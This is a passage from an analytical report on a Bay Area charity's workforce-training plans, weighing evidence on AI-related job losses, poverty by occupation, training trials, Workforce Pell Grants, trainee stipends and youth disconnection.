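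Political opposition may also limit the boom. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in the November 2026 elections went against development. An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so someone who starts now will qualify around 2031, and nobody can forecast data-centre construction that far ahead. Construction jobs offer some protection if AI replaces office work, but much less if investors lose interest in AI.

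This is a reason to train people broadly more than a reason to avoid the trades. A qualified electrician can move from data centres to housing, hospitals or factories, while someone with a short course in installing server racks has fewer options. Construction unemployment was only 3.1 per cent in August, so most people with a recognised trade could find work at the time.

#### What robots could change in manufacturing

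Manufacturing is the hardest of the chosen fields to defend as AI-resilient. Exposure scores make factory work look fairly safe because they mostly measure what language models can do, but the main threat to factory workers is machinery. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that between 1990 and 2007, each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 per cent.

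Most of those robots repeated fixed movements, such as welding the same joint on each car. Better AI could let robots recognise and handle objects that vary in shape and position. They could then take over more packing, machine loading, stock handling and inspection, jobs that a short manufacturing course can lead to. Jobs installing and repairing the machines are likely to be safer, but they require longer training.

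Some manufacturers already plan to employ fewer workers. Procter & Gamble intends to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, a monthly count of announced layoffs by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that the company will use automation to do this. One company's plan doesn't establish a trend, and California's manufacturers added 3,400 jobs in October, according to Newsroom America's *California Added 148,700 Jobs in 2026 as Unemployment Fell* (2026). Still, a training provider would be wise to ask local employers which factory jobs they expect to keep into the 2030s.

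### How many jobs AI has cost so far

Employers have blamed AI for relatively few layoffs. Goldman counts 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, or about one for every 800 jobs in the country. Challenger separately counts 214,218 from 2023 through November 2026, two-thirds of them in 2026.

The number of job cuts that employers attributed to AI varied widely by month, with 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. Lichtenberg wrote in early December that the layoff count had "gone flat", which was true of the figures up to October but not of November's. AI accounted for 28 per cent of the cuts announced in November. Insurers and makers of consumer products were now citing AI alongside technology companies, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Even so, employers announced 692,510 cuts for all reasons in the first 11 months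 of 2026, 41 per cent fewer than a year earlier.

Such counts can be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since that sounds better to investors than weak sales. It may also leave jobs unfilled when people resign, and neither count includes those. As of June, Goldman estimated, using its own model of the net effect, that affected industries were losing about 11,000 jobs a month.

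The wider job market is weak but has not collapsed. The national unemployment rate was 4 per cent in November, and employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Trackers of AI's effect on jobs show different results. TechInformed's *California launches AI job tracker finds no statewide layoff surge* contrasts a cautious reading from the Budget Lab at Yale with data from Stanford and the payroll company ADP, which show slower growth in some occupations exposed to AI, especially for younger workers.

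Goldman expects AI to displace about one worker in 11 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). It expects most of the layoffs to come during a recession, because companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns. If Goldman is right, the low unemployment of 2026 is weak evidence that workers are safe, and people who train now may be looking for work in a much harder market.

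#### California and the Bay Area

California's unemployment rate fell from 5.1 per cent in September to 5 per cent in October, according to *Unemployment drops in the Tri-Counties* (Orozco, 2026). It had fallen for 11 months in a row. Announced job cuts in the state were 21 per cent lower in the first 11 months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025.

The state also has a better tool than most for spotting AI layoffs. When people claim unemployment insurance, they select their last occupation from a list, and the researchers score that occupation's exposure to AI. Highly exposed occupations accounted for 30.3 per cent of claims in 2023–2025, compared with 27.8 per cent in 2017–2019. Hyman and colleagues found no statistically significant increase and no statewide surge in AI-related layoffs. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), which updates these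 figures monthly, showed that claims from highly exposed occupations fell slightly in October, from about 50,500 a month to 49,800.

In the Bay Area, by contrast, unemployment claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than 50 per cent after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and were still elevated in May 2026. These figures cover the state's Bay-Peninsula planning area, which excludes Oakland and the rest of the East Bay. AI probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because the average exposure of the region's claimants began rising several months before ChatGPT's release and peaked in mid-2023, when technology companies were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. AI is a better explanation for claims staying high in 2025 and 2026. Hyman and colleagues think it played some part but say their data can't prove it.

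Across California, the increase in claims was concentrated among college graduates, who are not the workers Tipping Point usually helps. Monthly claims from people with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed jobs rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were about 16,000 in May 2026.

Low-income workers could be losing jobs without appearing in the tracker. It doesn't count undocumented and self-employed workers, who can't claim unemployment benefits, or many young people, who haven't worked long enough to qualify. It also doesn't count vacancies that employers never fill. But the evidence doesn't yet show AI putting large numbers of poor Bay Area residents out of work. Tipping Point is preparing people for losses it expects, which can be sensible, provided the training would be worth having even if the losses are small.

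### Poverty among people who already do these jobs

A job that AI is expected to spare can still leave a family poor. In 2023, according to the appendix to Tipping Point Community's 2025 poverty report, the poverty rate was 23.4 per cent for families with a construction worker, 15.6 per cent for those with a worker in education or health, and 6.6 per cent for those with one in manufacturing. Adding people just above the poverty line brings the construction figure to 43.5 per cent. The report gives no separate rate for energy, because it groups utilities with shops, warehouses and transport.

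Poverty rates by occupation give a better idea of what a training course might lead to than rates by industry. The industry rates make manufacturing look like the best choice for a poor family, but Bay Area manufacturers include companies that design chips and medical devices, and many of their employees are engineers and managers. Families of production workers are grouped with those of construction, installation and farm workers, and this group had a poverty rate of 25.3 per cent.

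Healthcare has a similar divide. The table shows 2023 Bay Area poverty rates alongside national job projections. The categories do not match exactly, since the poverty report combines some occupations.

| Occupation group | Projected change in US jobs, 2025–35 | Poverty rate, Bay Area families |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | +8.0% | 7.2% |
| Healthcare support | +13.3% | 27.3% (with social service and personal care) |
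| Production | −0.4% | 25.3% (with construction, installation and farming) |
| Computer and mathematical | +7.3% | 3.3% (with engineering) |
| Sales | −1.4% | 17.6% |
| Office and administrative support | −4.0% | 17.1% |

Healthcare support is the fastest-growing occupational group in the country, and California's tracker gives nursing assistants as an example of low AI exposure, so their jobs look resilient. Yet families of healthcare support workers were nearly four times as likely to be poor as the families of nurses, technicians and other practitioners. They were also more likely to be poor than the families of office workers, whose jobs are at risk from AI. A charity that moved a clerk from an exposed office job into home care could therefore make her family poorer, even if her new job was safer.

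These rates describe the people who now do the jobs and don't measure how a job changes a family's income. Care workers often work part time, and many are the only earner at home. Construction includes day labourers as well as unionised electricians, whose pay in San Francisco is among the highest of any manual trade in the country. A course that leads to a union apprenticeship would probably do far better than the 23.4 per cent suggests. But the difference between 7.2 and 27.3 per cent in healthcare is too wide for survey error to explain, and it gives Tipping Point a reason to favour courses that train licensed nurses and technicians, or courses for assistants that lead to those jobs.

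### What trials of sector-based training have found

Researchers have tested this kind of training unusually well, using randomised trials. They assign applicants by lot to a programme or a comparison group, so that they can credit later differences in earnings to the programme. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Lawrence Katz, Jonathan Roth, Richard Hendra and Kelsey Schaberg reviewed the main trials and found that the programmes raised earnings after training by between a little over 10 per cent and more than 30 per cent, which is a lot for job training.

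WorkAdvance was the largest of the reviewed trials. Between 2011 and 2013, it enrolled about 2,560 people with low family incomes who were either out of work or earning less than $15 an hour. Four organisations in New York, Ohio and Oklahoma gave them career coaching, training for a particular industry, help finding a job and support after they started work, at a cost of roughly $5,200 to $6,700 a person.

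The results depended heavily on the organisation, even though all four followed the same model. Per Scholas, which trained people in the Bronx for computer support jobs, raised earnings by about a quarter in the second year, and the gains lasted at least five years after enrolment. Organisations in Ohio and Tulsa that trained people for manufacturing, healthcare and transport produced smaller gains that were less certain in later years. A Brooklyn organisation that mainly trained people to remove asbestos and other hazards from buildings had no clear effect on earnings.

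Project QUEST, in San Antonio, is the closest match to Tipping Point's plans for healthcare. Starting in 2006, its trial enrolled about 400 low-income adults, mostly women, who wanted to work as nurses, medical technicians or in similar jobs. The programme supported them through community college courses lasting up to three years by providing tuition money, counselling and weekly group meetings, and it cost a little over $10,000 a person. Participants earned less than the comparison group at first because they were studying, but they were earning more by the third year and still earned about $5,000 a year more in the ninth.

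Older evidence for construction and manufacturing comes from Milwaukee. Sheila Maguire and colleagues tested programmes in three cities, with nearly 1,300 people in all, in *Tuning In to Local Labor Markets* (2010). The Milwaukee programme, a partnership of employers and unions, ran courses of two to eight weeks, mostly in construction, manufacturing and healthcare. Its participants earned about a quarter more than the comparison group over the two years of the study, which ended just before the effects of the 2008 recession on building work would have shown.

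Katz and his co-authors found that WorkAdvance raised earnings mainly by getting people into better-paid industries and occupations, and less by increasing the number of people in work. They gave two main explanations. First, the programmes taught skills, with recognised certificates, that many employers would value. An individual employer has little reason to pay for such training, since a rival can hire the worker afterwards. Second, the programmes helped people without degrees or connections overcome barriers to good jobs, partly because employers came to trust the organisations' judgement of candidates.

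On this account, the programmes worked because they gave people access to well-paid jobs that were hard to enter. Tipping Point's label depends instead on whether AI can do the job. Some jobs, such as nursing and electrical work, meet both criteria, but home care meets only the second because almost anyone can already get a job in it.

Per Scholas, which has some of the strongest and most durable trial results, trained people for computer support, a field that now looks exposed to AI. Year Up, a programme for young adults that also did well in a trial, placed many of its students in technology and finance. These trials show that training can move low-income people into growing, well-paid fields, but not that it works equally well in the fields Tipping Point has chosen. For healthcare, a large trial suggests that it doesn't.

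#### Weaker results at larger scale

The federal Health Profession Opportunity Grants paid to train welfare recipients and other low-income adults across the country for healthcare jobs. Researchers randomly assigned more than 13,000 applicants either to be offered the training or to a comparison group. People offered the training were more likely to complete a course and to work in healthcare, but they earned no more than the comparison group after three or six years. Many had trained as nursing assistants or for other entry-level jobs. Moving from a shop job to a nursing assistant's job changes a worker's sector without raising their pay much, which fits the poverty rates above.

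General retraining has an even weaker record. Between 2011 and 2013, researchers in 28 US areas studied services for jobseekers under the Workforce Investment Act, then the main federal law on job training. One group could get only basic help, such as job listings. A second could also see a career counsellor, and a third could apply for training money as well, usually a voucher worth a few thousand dollars for a course of their choice. Counselling raised earnings, but access to training money did not raise them further by any amount the researchers could detect within 30 months.

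That result is weaker evidence against vouchers than it seems, because many people without them found training elsewhere, so the groups differed only modestly in how much training they received. Thirty months may also be too short for the benefits of longer courses to appear, as Project QUEST's slow start suggests. Even so, sector programmes do better, probably in part because they begin with employers' needs. A voucher lets people choose any approved course, whether or not local employers want the qualification.

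A training provider's costs also need to be compared with its results. Project QUEST cost $10,000 a person, more than WorkAdvance, but an earnings gain of $5,000 a year repays that within two years of when the gain starts. A $3,000 course that doesn't raise earnings never repays its cost. Tipping Point's unrestricted grants make this comparison difficult.

Even a large gain in earnings may not lift a family out of poverty. The hypothetical couple with two children described earlier were $1,715 below the poverty line. Earning $5,000 more would lift them over it only if they kept more than about a third of the money after taxes, lost benefits and any extra child care costs. Many families near that income would keep more than that, but some would not.

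### Whom the screening leaves out

Nearly all the successful programmes screen applicants. The organisations in WorkAdvance considered about five applicants for every one they found eligible and suitable. They tested applicants' reading and mathematics and interviewed them about their motivation. Some checked for drug use or criminal records, because employers in the industries they trained people for would do the same. Project QUEST required a high school diploma or its equivalent.

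The researchers drew lots only among people who had already passed the screening, so the programme and comparison groups were alike. But the gains apply to people like those who passed, and many of the poorest would not pass. In 2023 the poverty rate was 55.1 per cent in Bay Area families where nobody had finished high school, 34.8 per cent where the highest qualification was a high school diploma, and 8.9 per cent where someone had a bachelor's degree. A programme that requires a diploma excludes many people in the group with the highest poverty rate.

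Providers have practical reasons to screen applicants for basic skills. If a provider sends employers people who can't do the work, those employers will stop hiring its graduates, including the capable ones. Someone who can't yet follow the textbook will also gain little from a nursing course. Providers can widen access by teaching basic reading and mathematics first, often alongside job skills, but this costs more, and the trials provide little evidence on whether earnings would later rise as much.

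Tipping Point tends to fund the organisations it judges strongest, which could add to the problem. A provider can improve its completion rates and its trainees' starting wages by choosing applicants who would have done well anyway. Grantees could guard against this by reporting how many people applied, how many they turned away and why, alongside the results of those they trained. The figures would still miss people who never applied because they couldn't afford to stop working while they trained.

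## Paying people's living costs while they train

A free course can still cost a parent several thousand dollars in lost wages, childcare and travel. Tipping Point's second area of investment, work-based learning, addresses these costs through the Opportunity Fund, which the charity described five weeks after the gala in *The Missing Piece in Workforce Training* (2026). Over four years, the fund will give about 300 people money and coaching while they take earn-and-learn programmes, such as apprenticeships. Tipping Point thinks the costs of training are a particular obstacle for mothers.

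Trainees in these programmes earn wages, but they may still need help with living costs because a paid placement can offer fewer hours than the job they left. According to Tipping Point Community's May release, the fund also includes pre-apprenticeships, which are short courses that prepare people to apply for an apprenticeship and often pay little or nothing.

### A monthly budget for a parent in training

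A hypothetical single parent with one child earns $18 an hour. Tipping Point Community reports that people who finish its grantees' courses earn an average of $28 an hour, $8 to $12 more than local minimum wages. Those minimums are therefore about $16 to $20, and $18 is the midpoint.

The region's poverty line can serve as an estimate of her basic costs. In 2023 it was $52,715 for a family of four. The usual scale for adjusting poverty lines to family size puts one parent with one child at about 70 per cent of that, or $3,070 a month. That doesn't include childcare or fares. The $600 for these in the table is an assumption, and would be far too low to cover a full-time nursery place.

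| Per month | Full-time job | Paid training, 20 hours a week | Unpaid full-time course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages at $18 an hour | $3,120 | $1,560 | $0 |
| Basic living costs | $3,070 | $3,070 | $3,070 |
| Childcare and fares (assumed) | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| Shortfall | $550 | $2,110 | $3,670 |

The table leaves out taxes, tax credits and benefits such as CalFresh, which would probably close some of the gap. Even so, she was already short of money in her old job, and training would cost her another $1,560 a month in wages if she worked half time, or $3,120 if she didn't work at all. Over a 12-week course, she would lose $4,320 or $8,640.

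The course still looks like a good investment. At $28 an hour, she would earn about $1,730 a month more than before, enough to recover the $8,640 in five months. That estimate is optimistic because $28 is an average for people who finished, and some of them would have found better jobs anyway. But she has to pay the rent before she earns the higher wage, so a parent with no savings may have to turn down a course that would have paid for itself within a year.

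### How the Opportunity Fund works

Tipping Point will recruit participants through four of its employment grantees. It mentions healthcare and construction as likely careers.

JVS offers the widest choice of courses. Besides the IT support specialists and data analysts mentioned earlier, it trains medical and dental assistants, imaging technicians, and people who maintain vehicles and water systems, according to Tipping Point's *Investor Report September 2025*. Tipping Point reports that about 80 per cent of JVS graduates find a job, at an average of $30 an hour. JobTrain, based in Menlo Park, has long run courses for healthcare assistants, building workers and cooks. Last year 86 per cent of its trainees finished, and graduates started on an average of $27 an hour.

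Rising Sun Center for Opportunity runs a construction pre-apprenticeship that leads to union apprenticeships. Participants train for 10 to 12 weeks, then get a year of help finding and keeping a job. Applicants need a high school diploma or its equivalent, fluent English and their own transport, according to *Join a construction training program for adults*, a listing in One Degree's directory of local services. The course is free, but these requirements exclude some of the poorest applicants, and a stipend would remove only the transport barrier.

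Opportunity Junction, in eastern Contra Costa County, prepares people for healthcare and office jobs. It developed its career coaching model with Tipping Point, which has featured a client who found work in nursing through the coaching. Given the outlook for office jobs, the office course would be an awkward choice for a fund that is part of an appeal about AI.

#### Payments, eligibility and cost

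In its June announcement, Tipping Point did not give the size of the payments, the eligibility rules or a start date, or say whether it would choose recipients by lottery. The size matters most to the trainees. A payment of $200 a month would cover bus fares and little else, while $1,500 would nearly replace the wages the hypothetical parent loses by working half time.

Two local cash programmes and a state bill suggest what the fund might pay. In an Oakland trial, the Center for Guaranteed Income Research at the University of Pennsylvania followed 300 low-income families who received $500 a month for 18 months. Alameda County gave young people leaving foster care $1,000 a month for two years, with optional coaching, according to Chapin Hall (2026), a research centre at the University of Chicago. In its 2019–20 session, the California Legislature considered a bill to fund up to $5,000 a year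 in support for each low-income trainee.

If the Opportunity Fund made the same payments to 300 people, they would total $2.7 million at the Oakland rate, $7.2 million at the Alameda rate, or $1.5 million for one year at the bill's rate. That is 4 to 18 per cent of the $40.3 million, before the cost of coaching and research. The Opportunity Fund will therefore probably take a small part of the money, unless Tipping Point is planning unusually generous payments.

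### What apprenticeships and financial support have achieved

Tipping Point calls earn-and-learn programmes "among the most effective workforce training strategies" but cites no study. The best-known American evidence on apprenticeships is favourable, though it doesn't come from a randomised trial. *An Effectiveness Assessment and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Registered Apprenticeship in 10 States* (Debbie Reed and colleagues, 2012) estimated that apprentices earned about $6,600 more than similar non-participants in the sixth year after enrolling.

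Employers choose their own apprentices, so researchers can rarely assign places randomly. Reed and her colleagues adjusted for earlier earnings and background, but employers may also pick people for their reliability or connections, which are much harder to measure. Their estimate may therefore be too high. It also measures the value of the apprenticeship itself, but the Opportunity Fund needs evidence on whether money and coaching help people who would otherwise not enroll or would drop out.

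#### Money combined with coaching

The closest model is One Million Degrees, a Chicago programme that gives community college students financial help along with academic, personal and career support. In a randomised trial, the offer of a place raised enrolment, persistence and the share of students who earned a two-year degree within three years. *Unpacking the Long-Term Impact of Holistic Supports for Community College Students* (2026) shows that the gains lasted at least eight years. The programme led people to complete degrees they would not otherwise have earned and helped some finish sooner. But degrees take much longer than most of the courses Tipping Point funds, so these students had more time to run out of money and more to gain from steady support.

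Trials outside education offer similar but less certain evidence. Evans, an economist at the University of Notre Dame, and his co-authors tested intensive case management with temporary financial help for people who had sought aid from a local charity. Two years later, participants had better work and housing outcomes than the comparison group. The programme seemed to help people with whatever they lacked. Those with a home but no job tended to find work, and those without stable housing tended to find it. Evans and his co-authors describe that pattern as exploratory.

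*How do holistic wrap-around anti-poverty programs affect employment and individualized outcomes?* by Espinosa, Evans and colleagues evaluated a similar programme, with a much less precise result. It estimated that the programme raised employment by 9 percentage points after three years, but the true effect could have been anywhere from close to zero to 18 points. It found no strong evidence of progress on participants' other goals.

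How long the money lasts also seems to matter. MDRC's *Lessons from a Statewide Transfer Grant Program* describes a randomised trial of grants to Texas community college students. The effects of the autumn grant shrank slightly by spring among students offered only that one, but grew among students offered a second grant. A stipend that stops halfway through an apprenticeship might lose some of its effect in the same way.

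#### More people finished, but they didn't earn more

The most sobering evidence comes from an experiment with Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income undergraduates. Students could normally use them only for programmes of at least 15 weeks. Between 2012 and 2017, the Education Department let some colleges offer them for courses as short as eight weeks, and researchers randomly chose which applicants were offered one. Thomas, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) reported the effects on employment and earnings in *The Effects of Expanding Pell Grant Eligibility for Short Occupational Training Programs*.

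The offer raised enrolment and completion by about 10 percentage points, according to the Institute of Education Sciences, the department's research arm. More than half of those offered a grant used it, and the average grant was $1,800. But the offer did not increase employment or earnings in the medium or long term. The What Works Clearinghouse (2021), which reviews education research for the government, gave its highest rating for design to an earlier report on the trial, with 2,684 students.

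The simplest explanation is that many of the courses weren't worth much to employers, so getting more people through them didn't raise their pay. The federal healthcare training trial described earlier had much the same result. *Don't Write Off Workforce Pell Grants*, from the Washington think tank AEI, argues that later proposals deserve a better chance because they restrict grants to courses that pass quality tests.

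The trial could also have missed a real benefit from the courses. Suppose finishing a course raised someone's pay by $5,000 a year, and the offer of a grant led 10 more people in every 100 to finish. Average earnings among everyone offered a grant would then rise by only $500. A trial of 2,684 people could reliably detect a difference of about $2,200, assuming two equal groups and a standard deviation of $20,000 in annual earnings. The trial is therefore good evidence against large gains, but weaker evidence that the courses were worthless.

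The result suggests that Tipping Point should choose courses for the Opportunity Fund before setting stipends, because a stipend can't make up for a course that leads to low-paid work.

### What public grants will cover

Tipping Point hopes the fund will also influence public policy. It supported *The Missing Piece*, a report by one of its grantees, the California EDGE Coalition, a network of employers, unions and training groups. The report argues that financial aid suits traditional students much better than adults who are training for a job. *How California is Building an Inclusive System of Flexible Financial Support* (Paredes-Arzola, 2025) summarises the report's findings and recommendations.

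One of its examples is Cal Grant C, a state grant for vocational students. California authorises nearly 8,000 awards a year but issued fewer than 2,500 in 2023–24, and more than half of those went to students at for-profit institutions. The coalition blames outdated rules and wants the state to simplify applications and make clear that students can spend the money on basic needs. It also notes that only a fraction of people in the state's workforce programmes get direct help, even where the programmes allow it.

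The coalition's largest proposal is a state fund that would pay monthly stipends to trainees who can't get federal aid, or cover their basic needs in other ways, starting with a pilot. A 2021 bill, SB 61, proposed spending $50 million on a similar pilot but failed to advance. The coalition cites similar programs in Washington, Ohio and three other states. The Opportunity Fund could supply some of the evidence legislators would want before trying again.

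Any such stipend has to avoid reducing the benefits a family already receives. CalFresh payments fall by roughly 30 cents for each extra dollar of countable income, so a $1,000 stipend that counted in full could leave a family only $700 better off. AB 42, a recent California law, stops scholarships and other student aid from reducing college students' CalFresh, but it might not cover a charity's payments to an apprentice who isn't in college.

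#### Workforce Pell Grants

The federal spending law of July 2025, whose cuts prompted Tipping Point's $1 billion pledge, also created Workforce Pell Grants. Since 1 July 2026, students have been able to use them for courses that last at least eight but less than 15 weeks and include 150 to 599 hours of teaching. Everyone who qualifies gets a grant. The Congressional Research Service's *Workforce Pell Grants* (2026) estimates that about 190,000 people a year will use them, at a cost of about $3.2 billion over ten years. That is less than $1,700 a person, close to the average in the earlier trial.

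The grant amount depends on need and the length of the course. Colleges start with the student's annual award, up to $7,395, and multiply it by the share of a full academic year that the course represents, measured in weeks or hours, whichever gives the smaller share. A student with the maximum award who takes an 11-week, 375-hour course would receive $3,081 if the college's full year is 26 weeks and 900 hours. The U.S. Department of Education's *Calculation of a Federal Pell Grant for an eligible workforce program* gives examples ranging from $123 to $3,982.

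The size of a student's grant can depend almost as much on how the college measures its courses as on how long they are. In one of the department's examples, a student with a $5,395 annual award takes 150 hours of classes over ten weeks. The college counts the classes as credits, so the grant is about $390. Under the clock-hour formula, it would be about $900.

Students can use the grant for living costs, but only what is left after tuition and fees (Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board, 2026). A low-income Californian at a community college may pay little or no tuition and could keep most of the grant. Even then, the largest example comes to $284 a week for 14 weeks, compared with $720 a week from a full-time job at $18 an hour. The State of New Jersey tells applicants that the grant typically covers tuition, fees and books, and directs them to another federal programme for help with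 childcare and transport.

Several other rules limit its use for people Tipping Point wants to help:

- Only accredited institutions can offer the courses. An outside organisation can teach up to a quarter of one, or up to 49 per cent if it sponsors a registered apprenticeship, according to U.S. Department of Education's *Trump Administration Implements Workforce Pell Grant Provisions* (2026). A nonprofit without accreditation would need a college as a partner.
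- Students must be citizens or eligible noncitizens, and most need a high school diploma or its equivalent. California has its own route for adults without one who enrol in an approved career pathway.
- They can't take out federal student loans for the same course, so a parent can't borrow from the government to cover the rest of her rent.
- At least 70 per cent of students must finish the course, and 70 per cent of those who finish must find work.

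The law also includes an earnings test, which requires graduates' median earnings, adjusted for local prices, to exceed $23,940 by at least the price of the course. A $4,000 course therefore needs median earnings of $27,940. A Bay Area course would need somewhat more because of the price adjustment, but probably still less than the $36,900 that the invented parent needs to reach the poverty line, so passing the test would not prove that a course's graduates can support a family. The government won't apply the test until 2030–31, according to *Financial Aid for Workforce Programs* (2026) by TICAS, a college affordability group.

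A private stipend could also make a trainee lose her federal grant. Under the U.S. Department of Education's *Accountability in Higher Education and Access through Demand-driven Workforce Pell* (2026), students lose their Pell Grant for the year if state, college and private grants together cover their full cost of attendance, including housing and food. Suppose a college sets that cost at $9,000 and a trainee has $2,000 in other aid. If the Opportunity Fund's payments counted as grant aid, she would lose her Pell Grant once they reached $7,000. Tipping Point will need to consider this limit when setting payments for trainees who also receive Pell Grants.

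The federal grants have been slow to start. Only 12 states had set up ways for colleges to apply by the end of June, according to *'Workforce Pell' kicks off, but colleges find that few programs qualify* (Nadworny, 2026). California opened its application portal on 15 October (California Student Aid Commission, *California Opens New Workforce Pell Grant Application Portal for Institutions*, 2026). The state and then the federal government must approve each course before anyone can use a grant for it.

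California has opened Cal Grant C to courses as short as eight weeks. The grant pays community college students at most $1,094 a year for books, tools and equipment, and less for short courses. TICAS warns that the new wording could let the state pay for courses too weak to qualify for Workforce Pell.

### What 300 people can reveal

Researchers at Georgetown University will study whether the fund's money and coaching improve participation, retention and wage growth. Tipping Point promises a "rigorous evaluation" but has not described the method. It plans to support all of the roughly 300 people it recruits, so any comparison group might have to consist of people it did not recruit. Unless a lottery decides who gets support, recipients might do better only because the grantees picked the most determined applicants.

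This example is hypothetical, and the actual design may differ. Suppose Georgetown's researchers randomly assigned 150 of 300 applicants to receive support and the other 150 to train without it, and that 90 people in this comparison group, or 60 per cent, finished their training.

Even if the support did nothing, the two completion rates would differ a little by chance. The typical size of that chance difference, called the standard error, is

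√(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/150 + 1/150)) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points.

Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of mistaking chance for a real effect, which means the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. They also want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80 per cent power, and that adds another 0.84. The smallest effect they could reliably detect is therefore 2.8 × 5.7, or about 16 points. Completion would have to rise from 60 to 76 per cent, or from 90 people to 114. (A more exact formula, which allows for the variation to shrink as completion rises, gives 15.)

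This study could miss a smaller benefit. If the support raised completion by 10 percentage points, as the short-course Pell Grants did, the study would have a less than even chance of detecting the increase. It would need about 350 people in each group to detect it reliably.

| Illustrative design | Smallest reliably detectable rise from 60% |
|---|---|
| 300 supported, 300 not | 11 points |
| 150 supported, 150 not | 16 points |
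| 100 given money, 100 given money and coaching, 100 given neither | 19 points between any two groups |
| One grantee's trainees only, about 37 in each group | 32 points |

Tipping Point writes that there is little evidence on which kinds of financial assistance work best. A study of this size could hardly answer that question, because each extra type of payment would leave fewer people in each group. If everyone gets both money and coaching, the researchers won't be able to separate the effects of the money from those of the coaching. They could still test whether the whole package works, which would help a legislator decide whether to fund it.

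An effect on completion would also be hard to detect because 84 per cent of trainees across Tipping Point's job training grantees already finish. If the comparison group finished at that rate, support would have to raise completion to about 95 per cent for the study to detect the effect reliably. The fund may do more for people who would never have enrolled without it, but to measure that, researchers would have to hold the lottery before enrolment and follow people who decided not to train.

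An effect on wages would be even harder to detect. With 150 people in each group and the same $20,000 variation in annual earnings as before, the study could reliably detect a difference of at least about $6,500 a year. Suppose support raised completion by 16 points and everyone who finished because of it went from $18 to $28 an hour, a gain of $20,800 a year in full-time work. Averaged over everyone offered support, the gain would be about $3,300, half of what the study could reliably detect. Adjusting for people's earlier earnings would let the study detect somewhat smaller differences. Georgetown's researchers could also combine their results with those of similar trials. When Espinosa and colleagues pooled studies this way, the results indicated a moderately positive effect on employment.

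## Support for people aged 15 to 24

People who spend part of their late teens or early twenties out of both school and work tend to earn much less in their thirties. With its third area of investment, Tipping Point Community aims to prevent this by coordinating help with education, employment and housing for people aged 15 to 24. Tipping Point calls these years the "critical decade" because they shape people's finances long afterwards. It also wants to prepare young people for a changing job market, which matters more if AI is removing the junior jobs where people used to learn.

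### Young people out of school and work

About 56,000 people aged 16 to 24 in and around the area Tipping Point serves were disconnected in 2022. Lewis, Powers and colleagues (2024), in *Broad Recovery, Persistent Inequity*, counted 39,800 in the San Francisco and Oakland metropolitan area and 16,200 in the San Jose area. The rates were 8.9 and 7.5 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent nationally, and both local rates had fallen by more than a quarter since 2012. The rate among Black young people in the San Francisco area was 14.9 per cent.

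The count is a snapshot of people who had not attended school in the past three months and did no work in the week before the survey. It includes a waiter between jobs, but not someone who worked a single four-hour shift that week. PPIC's *How Are California's Young Adults Faring Economically* describes disconnection as temporary for most people, with about 5 per cent out of work and school two years in a row. The survey also misses many homeless young people, whom the housing part of Tipping Point's plan would presumably serve.

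California's youth disconnection rate fell from 11.2 per cent in 2022 to 10.7 per cent in 2023, according to Measure of America's *Youth Disconnection in America 2025* (2025). Because 2023 was the first full year after ChatGPT came out, these figures can't rule out a later effect from AI.

#### The earnings gap

Lewis and her colleagues also used a survey that has followed Americans for more than fifty years to see how people fared later in life. By their thirties, people who had been in school or work throughout their teens and early twenties earned $38,400 a year more than those who had been disconnected, and were 42 per cent more likely to have a job. An earlier estimate of the earnings gap, from 2018, was $31,000, according to Measure of America's *Disconnected Youth*. Inflation accounts for most or all of the difference between the two estimates, so the newer figure may be the old one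 in current prices.

Disconnection alone can't explain the whole gap. Disconnected young people are nearly three times as likely as others to have a disability, and the young women among them are more than four times as likely to be mothers. Many would have earned less even if they had never been out of school or work. Time out of school and work probably does lower their earnings somewhat, because it leaves them with less experience, fewer qualifications and nobody to give a reference. But a charity can't assume that each person it helps return to school will earn $38,400 more.

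Education helps predict who is at risk. Among Americans aged 22 to 24 whose highest qualification was a high school diploma, 24.1 per cent were disconnected, compared with 7.2 per cent of those with a two-year degree and 6.7 per cent of those with a bachelor's degree or higher. People who finish degrees differ in other ways too, but the small gap between the last two groups suggests that helping people complete community college could prevent disconnection as effectively as helping them reach university.

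### Poverty and homelessness among young adults

Young adults have the highest poverty rate of any age group in the region, a fact that averages for everyone aged 18 to 64 conceal. Tipping Point's *Poverty in the Bay* gives these rates:

| | Aged 18 to 24 | Margin of error | Aged 25 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-county Bay Area | 23.0% | ±1.7 | 11.0% |
| Alameda County | 25.0% | ±3.9 | 11.4% |
| Santa Clara County | 22.3% | ±3.0 | 10.3% |
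| Contra Costa County | 17.6% | ±4.7 | 10.9% |

The difference between Alameda and Santa Clara counties is within the margins of error, but in both, young adults were about twice as likely to be poor as older working-age adults. Tipping Point gives no rates for young adults in the other three counties.

Tipping Point dates these figures to 2023, but the overall poverty rate in the same report, 13.2 per cent, matches neither of its other estimates for that year (12.2 and 16.3). The margin of error on the 13.2 is also only about half that of the ordinary single-year estimate. The researchers probably combined several years of data, in which case youth poverty in 2023 was likely higher than the table shows. However, the figures may overstate poverty because some of these young adults are students living away from home (Alameda County includes the University of California, Berkeley), and surveys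 can miss money from their parents.

#### The Youth Homelessness Initiative

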